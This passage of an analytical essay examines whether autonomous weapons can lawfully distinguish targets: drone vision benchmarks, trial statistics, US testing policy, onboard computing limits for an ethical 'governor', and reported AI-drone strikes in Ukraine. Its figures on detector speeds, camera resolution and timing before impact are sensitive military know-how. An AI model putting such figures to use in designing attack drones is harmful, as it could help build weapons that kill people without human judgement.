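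The team then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training photographs, and the score on camouflaged vehicles recovered to 69.9%. Covering parts of the photographs with black bars instead raised the score to 62.6%, so some of the improvement came from training on partly hidden vehicles. Neither method noticeably lowered the score on uncamouflaged vehicles. This training helps when designers know what camouflage to expect, but an enemy can switch to a kind they did not anticipate. There seem to be no comparable figures for people in unfamiliar clothing or in disguise.

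### Weapons, uniforms, gestures and emblems

A legal assessment requires more than locating people in an image. One of the simpler further questions is whether someone is armed, but a one-metre rifle in the 4,000-pixel image would be about 20 pixels long and one pixel wide. Once the detector had shrunk the image, the rifle would be three pixels long and less than one pixel wide, and might disappear.

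Public research on detecting guns mostly uses closer views. *ArmFormer* (2025) found no consistent dataset of firearms, so it assembled 8,097 pictures from Google's Open Images and a database of guns in films. It also removed distracting background from the pictures, which a drone's camera cannot do in advance. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) identifies the main causes of error as partly hidden weapons and background objects that look like guns. It adds information about a person's pose, which can reveal a gun that is hard to see. Pose would help less with a farmer who carries a long tool the way a soldier carries a rifle.

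No public benchmark appears to test whether software can tell armed people from unarmed people in drone footage. Public benchmarks cover uniforms only slightly better. The images that Shuvo and colleagues used have a "soldier" class but no civilian class, so a high score would not show that the software avoids labelling civilians as soldiers. Across all seven classes, their detector missed 33% to 45% of the labelled objects, depending on the type of image, and 25% to 38% of its detections were wrong.

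*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade of research, divides the public datasets for detecting people from the air into those that label only people and those that also label other objects. Several serve a particular purpose, such as finding swimmers for rescue teams. In one, the drones flew only two to eight metres above the ground.

Drones can recognise some gestures well. Perera, Law and Chahl (2019, *UAV-GESTURE*) filmed people outdoors giving 13 signals taken from aircraft and helicopter handling, and their software identified 91.9% correctly. But these are standard signals from people who want the drone to understand them. DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, points out that international law prescribes no particular way to surrender, so anyone building a surrender dataset would first have to decide which behaviour to include. No public dataset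 of this kind seems to exist.

Research on casualties is more relevant to the law protecting the wounded. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses drone video and wearable sensors to help medics decide whom to treat first. It classified people's actions with 85.7% accuracy on the team's own drone footage. About one answer in seven was wrong, and an autonomous weapon would act on such errors without a medic to correct them. The weapon also couldn't rely on wearable sensors, because an attacker can't expect enemy soldiers to wear them.

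Emblems ought to be easier, since a red cross has a fixed shape and colour. Devitt and colleagues use them as the simple example in a set of recognition problems they call "easy to difficult, but not impossible". That is plausible, but there appears to be no public benchmark for finding medical emblems from the air, where the cross may be faded, in shadow or only a few pixels wide.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that medical units and wounded soldiers transmit a signal, so that a weapon would not have to rely on its camera. Fighters could misuse such a signal, so the journal version, *A next generation protective emblem*, considers encryption and ways to check that it is genuine.

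Militaries may have tested some of these abilities in secret, but without published results neither side of the dispute can show whether machines recognise surrendering soldiers or armed civilians better than troops do.

### Models that describe a whole scene

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, could supply some of what detectors leave out. They can describe how people and objects relate, for example that men with rifles are standing guard while others carry a stretcher indoors.

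One public dataset, MOCO, tests a related skill, which is describing military scenes in words. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025) says it contains military images from low-flying drones and ground vehicles, each with five written captions. It has 7,192 images for training and 257 for testing. Researchers usually score captions by how closely the wording matches what people wrote, which is a poor guide to legal status. "Three soldiers stand beside a truck" and "three farmers stand beside a truck" differ by one word, so a caption that mistakes farmers for soldiers could still score well.

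*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language model on real war footage, with uneven results. The researchers cut 289 pictures of vehicles out of three public videos from Ukraine and labelled them by function, such as military truck or self-propelled artillery. The model had no special training for the task. It represents images and labels as points in the same mathematical space and picks the label nearest to each image.

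The model was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The researchers attribute the differences to video quality. An average would have hidden that the model was wrong more often than right on the second video. Even the two higher scores may be inflated, because the videos could have been in the model's training data.

That model only matches pictures to labels. The leading general-purpose models of late 2026 can reason about a scene at length and may do much better. Testing them properly would require footage of people whose real status the testers know, because a model can produce a detailed and convincing account of a man's behaviour and still be wrong about which side he is on.

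### How many trials would be enough

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon mistakes protected people for targets less than once in 10,000 encounters, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a single failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* such trials, testers can reject any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This limit reaches 1 in 10,000 when *n* is about 30,000.

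A weapon that is better than required can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, it will average 1.5 failures in 30,000 trials and has only a 22% chance of having none. After one failure, the testers would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

Thirty thousand images may amount to fewer than 30,000 independent trials. The European test's 3,316 frames came from only 80 videos, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If each video counts as one trial, a perfect result on all 80 would show only that the failure rate is below about 4%.

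The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 300 of the 30,000 trials took place in smoke, they could show only that the failure rate in smoke is below about 1%, however well the weapon did in clear air. Testers could run another 30,000 trials in smoke, then at night, in snow and in crowded streets, but they can't cover every combination, and the enemy will look for conditions the testers missed.

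Simulation makes large numbers of trials affordable, but 30,000 simulated trials without a failure show only that the weapon works in the simulator. Testers need real trials to find out how far those results apply outside it.

Testers can make better use of limited trials by looking for patterns in the failures. Alblas and colleagues built a tool that groups similar test images, whether or not the software classified them correctly, and uses a language model to describe what each group has in common. Testers can then check whether errors are concentrated in one group, such as snowy scenes. The tool identified blur, rain and snow that the team had added to photographs of dogs. On military images, its descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers do not think it is ready to work without people.

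Trials of a governed weapon should test the camera, the recognition software, the evidence generator and the rules working together, not just the detector. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 papers from 2013 to 2023 and concluded that nobody can fully assure the reliability of autonomous weapons, partly because their subsystems interact unpredictably.

### American testing policy and ASIMOV

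The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic tests, including against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Engineers must retest a system after changes to check that its safety features still work. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

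The directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of trials. This allows testing to vary by weapon, since a missile interceptor at sea and a drone in a city should not have to pass the same test. But a weapon can also satisfy the directive without anyone having shown that it recognises a surrendering soldier.

The policy may change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, warns that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, which matters because the definition determines which weapons need the extra review. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026.

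In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kate Conroy (2024), who published the work on emblem detection under the name Devitt, wants tests to include legally relevant facts from the start. She asks for measures and scenarios based on humanitarian law, so that evaluators can judge a weapon before deployment. She thinks developers can make these weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, citing guns that defend ships at close range. Her main worry is that too few people are investing in such controls.

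DARPA's ASIMOV programme aims to give military testers a common language for rating the ethical difficulty of a scenario. A pass rate means little unless testers know how hard the scenarios were. For example, a lone tank in an empty desert is easier to judge than armed guards at a clinic. DARPA wants its contractors to build software that generates many variations of a scenario, from easy to hard. The programme also includes a group of advisers on ethics, law and society.

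DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December 2024, each for a different approach. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes ASIMOV as a 24-month programme and compares the scale it is meant to produce with technology readiness levels, which engineers use to rate an invention's maturity.

A difficulty scale would make it harder for a developer to get a good pass rate by choosing easy scenarios. It might also test recognition, depending on what information the weapon's software receives. If the simulator supplies the fact that a man is wounded, as the 2009 simulations supplied the hospital's location to Arkin's governor, the test measures only what the software does with correct information.

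### Cummings's case for certification

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that testing should largely replace human control over each strike. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she objects that "meaningful human control" has no settled meaning. The phrase could describe someone who launches a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or someone who watches a screen and has seconds to call off the attack. Even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to react.

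She gives the example of two American F-15 fighters that shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi aircraft. One controller on a radar plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

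Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification". At the strategic layer, senior people decide in advance which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the military must prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies those targets, responds to unexpected events and respects the rules of engagement significantly better than people would in similar circumstances. She would also end American arms manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

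In her view, Tomahawk cruise missiles already meet this standard against buildings and bridges, because they navigate by stored terrain maps and do not have to learn what a target looks like. She thought weapons that identify moving or unexpected targets were far from meeting it in 2019. She showed that an image classifier could recognise a school bus in a normal position but not one lying on its side, which would be a common sight in a war. Current models are considerably better with unusual images, although the drop in performance on camouflaged vehicles is a similar failure. She believes armies would have a duty to use such a weapon if it proved better than people.

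Fixed targets are a less safe category than this suggests. As Cummings acknowledges, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of faulty maps and a poor review, when the intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The school in Minab was also a fixed building. Certifying the missile would not have prevented either strike, because the mistake was in the choice of target. Cummings replies that responsibility for such mistakes is at least clear. It has been less clear after Minab, where the software's role is still in dispute.

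Her standard for moving targets may be easier to test than an absolute one. If soldiers misidentify one person in 100 under certain conditions, about 300 trials without an error would show that the weapon does better. Testing against an absolute limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such trials. But someone would first have to measure the soldiers' error rate under the same conditions.

Even after a weapon is certified, somebody would have to judge before each mission whether the conditions match those of the trials, because trials in open country by day don't show how well the weapon would work in a town at night. This judgement is much easier for a short flight over a known area than for a search lasting hours.

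## Whether a governor can run on a small drone

Arkin's group designed its governor for a large drone that carried six weapons and could consult the US military's information network. Many autonomous weapons now appearing in wars are one-way attack drones, which carry a single explosive charge and destroy themselves on impact. Their onboard computers may cost only a few hundred dollars. Such a computer can check rules easily but has much more trouble establishing the facts the rules depend on.

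### Which parts of the work are heavy

Suppose a governor has 1,000 active rules with ten conditions each and checks all of them ten times a second. That makes 100,000 true-or-false tests a second. If each test takes ten processor instructions, the governor must run a million instructions a second, and even the cheap chips in household appliances can usually run tens of millions.

Storing a list of protected sites is easy too. A list of 100,000 hospitals, schools and places of worship, with 100 bytes for each site's position, size and type, would fill about 10 megabytes. Keeping the list current is harder, because somebody has to collect the changes and load a new version before each flight.

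The governor also needs an accurate position for the drone. Suppose it forbids strikes within 50 metres of a listed clinic, but jamming has disrupted satellite navigation and the drone's estimated position may be wrong by up to 100 metres. To allow for that error, the governor must forbid strikes within 150 metres, which makes the forbidden area nine times as large. In a city with many clinics and schools, these areas might cover almost everything.

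The amount of computing needed to search for a less harmful way to strike depends on how realistic the search is. Arkin's estimator draws circles around the point of impact. Comparing 1,000 release positions with 50 detected people and buildings would take 50,000 distance calculations for each weapon, which a small computer can do in a fraction of a second. But the circles don't account for walls, and predicting how a blast would travel down a street, or where people will have walked by the time the drone arrives, takes far more computing and a detailed model of the street.

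Recognition needs the most computation. Even a small detector performs billions of arithmetic operations on each image, and it has to process many images a second.

### Small onboard computers

Published tests of drone software often use Nvidia's Jetson Orin computers, which combine an ordinary processor with a graphics chip. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) lists the specifications of the smallest and largest Orin models below, and *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) tested the middle one. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), Liao, Kondle and colleagues measured the power draw of a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, with an added AI chip.

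| Computer | Power | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 with AI chip | About 6.6 W when answering questions about images | 8 GB, plus 8 GB on the AI chip |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 7–15 W | 8 GB |
| Jetson Orin NX | 10–40 W | 16 GB |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 15–60 W | 64 GB |

All of these can run an object detector in real time. The detector in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* analysed 24 images a second on the Orin Nano, at 11.4 watts, and 65 a second on the AGX Orin. The paper gives 20 images a second as the usual minimum for drones flying below 30 km/h. An attack drone flying at 25 metres a second, or 90 km/h, would travel about a metre between images on the Orin Nano.

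Faster detectors are usually less accurate. Two smaller detectors in the same test analysed 37 and 42 images a second, but their average precision on the looser measure was 2.9 and 4.4 points lower. In the traffic review's tests with the Orin NX limited to 10 watts, one detector analysed 44 images a second with a strict score of 23.8%. Another scored 25.2% but analysed only 25 images a second and used almost twice as much energy per image.

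Very small detectors have particular trouble with small objects. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026) added a high-resolution stage to a tiny detector and raised its score on small objects by 31% relative to the original. Detectors two to three times its size were still more accurate overall.

Engineers can also shrink a model by storing its numbers less precisely. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) tested this on fruit-detection software running on a Jetson Orin Nano Super. With 16-bit numbers and code optimised for the chip, the time per image fell from about 29 milliseconds to 6, with little loss of accuracy. Using 8-bit numbers instead saved almost no more time and lowered the strict score by 2 to 4 points.

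An average loss of a few points can include a larger loss on rare or small things, such as a faded emblem. Anyone certifying a weapon would therefore have to test the shrunken software that runs on the drone, not just the full-sized version.

Detectors can also miscount. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) found that a very small detector sometimes drew several boxes around one person in a crowd. A governor that counted boxes would then overestimate the number of bystanders, which is the safer mistake. It would underestimate the number if some people were hidden behind others.

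### Asking a model about the whole scene

Small vision-language models, which can describe a whole scene, now run on drone computers, but slowly.

Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, ran a model with 256 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, on a Jetson. They asked it about power lines and damaged bridges. Each answer took about 2.8 seconds and 26 joules of energy. Liao and colleagues tested a model with about two billion parameters on everyday pictures. At 25 metres a second, a drone would cover a lot of ground while waiting for either:

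| Model and computer | Time per answer | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| 256 million parameters, Jetson (Azimi and colleagues) | 2.8 s | 69 m |
| 2 billion parameters, Jetson Orin Nano Super (Liao and colleagues) | 5.6 s | 140 m |
| 2 billion parameters, Raspberry Pi with AI chip (Liao and colleagues) | 9.7 s | 243 m |

Azimi and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were right. Liao and colleagues graded answers to 25 questions, such as how many cars were in a picture or what a sign said. The model got 64% right on the Jetson and 60% on the Raspberry Pi. A closely related model that received a written description of each scene instead of the picture scored 80% and 76%.

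Twenty-five questions are too few for precise figures, and the two models are not identical. But the gap in scores resembles the governor's problem, because a person had already interpreted the visual information in the better-scoring version.

Making the Jetson answer faster also made it less accurate. When Liao and colleagues reduced the pictures from 1,120 to 448 pixels on the longer side, its accuracy fell from 60% to 48%. When they cut answers off after 32 tokens (words or parts of words), it fell to 32%, largely because the model had not finished answering. A designer could ask for a one-word answer, which their timings suggest would take the Jetson a little under a second, but Liao and colleagues didn't measure how accurate those answers would be.

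The limit on what onboard hardware can run is rising quickly. The drone in *GRaD-Nav++* (2025) used an image encoder with 150 million parameters and ran it only on every tenth control step, because each run pushed the delay above 120 milliseconds. By November 2026, a four-billion-parameter model in *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) was producing a token every 0.06 seconds on an Orin NX, down from half a second before the researchers optimised it. Their two-billion-parameter model needed 0.03 seconds per token, so a 60-token answer would take about two seconds, plus the time to process the image.

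A drone with a good radio link can use a much bigger computer on the ground. Azimi and colleagues' model took about 0.8 seconds to produce an answer over a fast connection, including the time to send the picture. Over a poor connection it took 3.9 seconds, longer than running the model on board. Without a connection, the drone can use only the onboard model.

### How much a camera can show before impact

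More computing power doesn't help if the image contains too little detail. Consider a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. At a range of 300 metres it covers a width of 2 × 300 × tan 30°, or about 346 metres, so each metre gets about 5.5 pixels. The table shows what that means for someone half a metre wide and 1.8 metres tall, standing upright and seen from the side:

| Range | Width of the view | Size of the person | Length of a one-metre rifle | Time to impact at 25 m/s |
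|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 346 m | 3 × 10 pixels | 6 pixels | 12 s |
| 150 m | 173 m | 6 × 20 pixels | 11 pixels | 6 s |
| 50 m | 58 m | 17 × 60 pixels | 33 pixels | 2 s |

At 50 metres the person fills about 1,000 pixels, which still counts as a small object in drone benchmarks. So until roughly two seconds before impact, everyone in view is in the size class that the software recognises least well. A wounded person lying down and seen end-on would fill even fewer pixels.

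The slower models miss this period altogether. If the two-billion-parameter model runs on the Jetson and starts processing an image taken at 300 metres, it finishes when the drone is 160 metres away. It can then process a second image, taken at 160 metres and showing the person 5 pixels wide, but it finishes only 20 metres from impact. A detector could still analyse about 48 images in the last two seconds, but it can only find and label objects.

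Calling off the strike takes time as well. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared will be 5 metres off its original course after one second and 20 metres off after two. If it detects a soldier's raised hands one second before impact, it may miss him but still come down close enough to kill him.

Large, fixed objects are much easier to spot. A red cross five metres wide on a flat roof, seen from directly above, covers about 28 pixels at 300 metres, so a governor would have far longer to detect a well-marked hospital than to detect a surrender.

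Designers can improve on these figures, but each remedy has a drawback. A camera with a narrower view puts more pixels on each person but leaves more bystanders outside the frame. A sharper camera produces more data for the computer to analyse. A quadcopter can slow down or hover, which gives it more time to analyse the scene but makes it easier to shoot down.

### What a jammed one-way drone loses

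Much of Arkin's governor depends on equipment and people outside the software. A one-way drone that has lost its radio link is without most of them:

| Function in the 2009 design | What it needs | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an identification with outside intelligence | A data link | Whatever somebody loaded before launch |
| Telling the operator why it blocked a strike | A data link | Nothing until someone recovers the drone |
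| Letting the operator stop or force a strike | A data link | Nothing |
| Choosing a less destructive weapon | Several weapons | One explosive charge |
| Choosing a better release position | Time and room to manoeuvre | Small changes to the point of impact |
| Waiting or taking another look | Time and battery power | Perhaps one more pass |
| Asking friendly forces to collect a prisoner | A data link and troops nearby | Nothing |

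The rules and the list of protected sites remain, but the governor can do little with them except let the strike continue or abort it. That makes it close to the veto-only device that Galliott and Scholz proposed, although in their scheme a person has already chosen the particular target.

Even aborting is a problem, because a one-way drone can't fly home and, like a missile, must come down somewhere with its explosive.

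*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that once jamming cuts a drone's link, only what people did before launch remains relevant to liability, and that they could escape responsibility for violations because they never saw the actual target. This seems too pessimistic about the attacker's legal duty. Launching a weapon that nobody can supervise is also a decision, and on the ICRC's reading an attacker cannot use the weapon's limits as an excuse. The argument is more persuasive about enforcement, since international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, and prosecutors would struggle to prove it against a commander who did not foresee that the drone would kill that person.

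An army can sometimes keep human control despite jamming. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Many others use AI only for the final approach, after a person has picked the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes Russia's Tyuvik, which entered serial production in 2025, as one of these.

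A governor might be most useful on those drones. The operator has already judged the target, so the software would only have to detect changes since then, such as a child walking into view. That is still hard to do in two seconds, but much easier than judging the whole scene from scratch.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone, which resembles a model aeroplane, exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

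The main account is Andrew Kramer's New York Times article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). It draws on Ukrainian military commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. They concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and choose its exact target there itself, most likely propane tanks.

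Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal one was flying in a group of about six, and none was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside the drones. The module from the gas station attack was not encrypted, so they could examine its stored terrain images, which helped the drone stay on course, and code that they said listed the kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

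These findings differ in strength. Nvidia confirmed that the module in the Times' photographs was a Jetson Orin, but the photographs showed two other drones that had survived largely intact. Meduza points out that the article does not show the fatal drone's wreckage. A missing antenna rules out a pilot controlling the drone by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The code is the best evidence that software picked the final target, but only Ukrainian officials have described it. Their account is plausible, since Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* had also reported on an intercepted Russian drone that could find and attack targets on its own.

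Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The drone failed to get round a building near the gas station, hit a wall and exploded. It did not mistake the three civilians for soldiers, so this was not the failure that critics of autonomous weapons predicted.

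A governor would not have prevented the crash, because the drone never proposed a strike on the wall. Better obstacle avoidance might have saved the three people, but it might also have let the drone hit the propane tanks, which could have killed others.

The choice of target was a bigger problem than the crash. A gas station is normally a civilian object, and Kramer describes no military use of this one. Local air defence officials told him Russia had been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres.

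A governor can't stop operators from choosing an unlawful target. With a strict limit on civilian harm, the software would probably have blocked an attack on propane tanks in a city with people nearby, but the operators could have left out that limit or the whole governor.

### The Ukrainian test

The earlier case involved soldiers. Around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, in a test that let the drones choose whom to kill. The test became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker.

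Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody was connected to the drones or could see their video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed". Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The claim rests on Kokhanovskyy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed it and warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. The piloted drones could find bodies afterwards, but they couldn't show whether a soldier had been wounded or had raised his hands before he died.

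As described, the drones did not try to distinguish civilians from combatants. If there really were no civilians in the area, the people who chose it had made that distinction in advance, as supporters of restricted settings recommend. Choosing such an area would not have protected soldiers who had surrendered or been incapacitated. A governor could have added a rule about surrender, but the drones would have had to recognise a surrender with no human operator on the link to consult.

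Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy wants them changed, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). He is now building a 64-drone battery that will intercept other aircraft and need a person only for the last step. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza had seen no reports of deaths from those tests by late August 2026.

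### Whether makers have reason to add a governor

The extra computing would cost little because a drone that recognises targets already carries a computer capable of checking rules. Copying the software is almost free. The expensive parts are collecting images of protected people and places and testing the governor. False alarms would also prevent some lawful strikes.

False alarms cost more on a one-way drone than on a larger aircraft, which can bring its bombs home. Suppose each drone costs $2,000, and a governor wrongly aborts one lawful strike in five, losing the drone each time. The army would then need an average of 1.25 drones per completed strike, adding $500 to the cost of each. That may be more than the price of the computer. A maker selling to an army short of drones would find the governor hard to justify unless the buyer had asked for it.

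There is little outside pressure in the other direction. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the draft text for the United Nations talks in November 2026 assigned no responsibility to the companies that build these systems. Component makers have little control over how others use their products. Nvidia describes the Jetson as a product for students, developers and startups and doesn't sell it in Russia, but resellers do. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile, and that Nvidia says it cannot track each device after sale. Anyone who bought a drone with a governor could also replace the software.

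Makers have a reason to stop their drones from killing the buyer's own troops. A weapon that attacks everything it detects is usable only where the army has no soldiers, so a drone that could hold its fire near friendly forces would be worth more. Once a maker has built that ability, adding a list of hospitals to avoid takes little extra work. Protecting civilians would take more, because soldiers can carry a signalling device and civilians generally don't.

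An army may also want to avoid wasting drones on decoys and wrecks, which requires better recognition. Better recognition would improve the information a governor receives, but it would also make the drone better at attacking whatever its operators chose, as in Zaporizhzhia.

Some experts told Kramer that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell has no way to detect what it will hit. A drone with even a crude veto, such as one that can recognise a marked hospital, is probably safer for civilians than a shell fired at the same street, but it may be more dangerous than a drone whose pilot is watching the street. Armies have a strong motive to replace piloted drones, because drone pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets.
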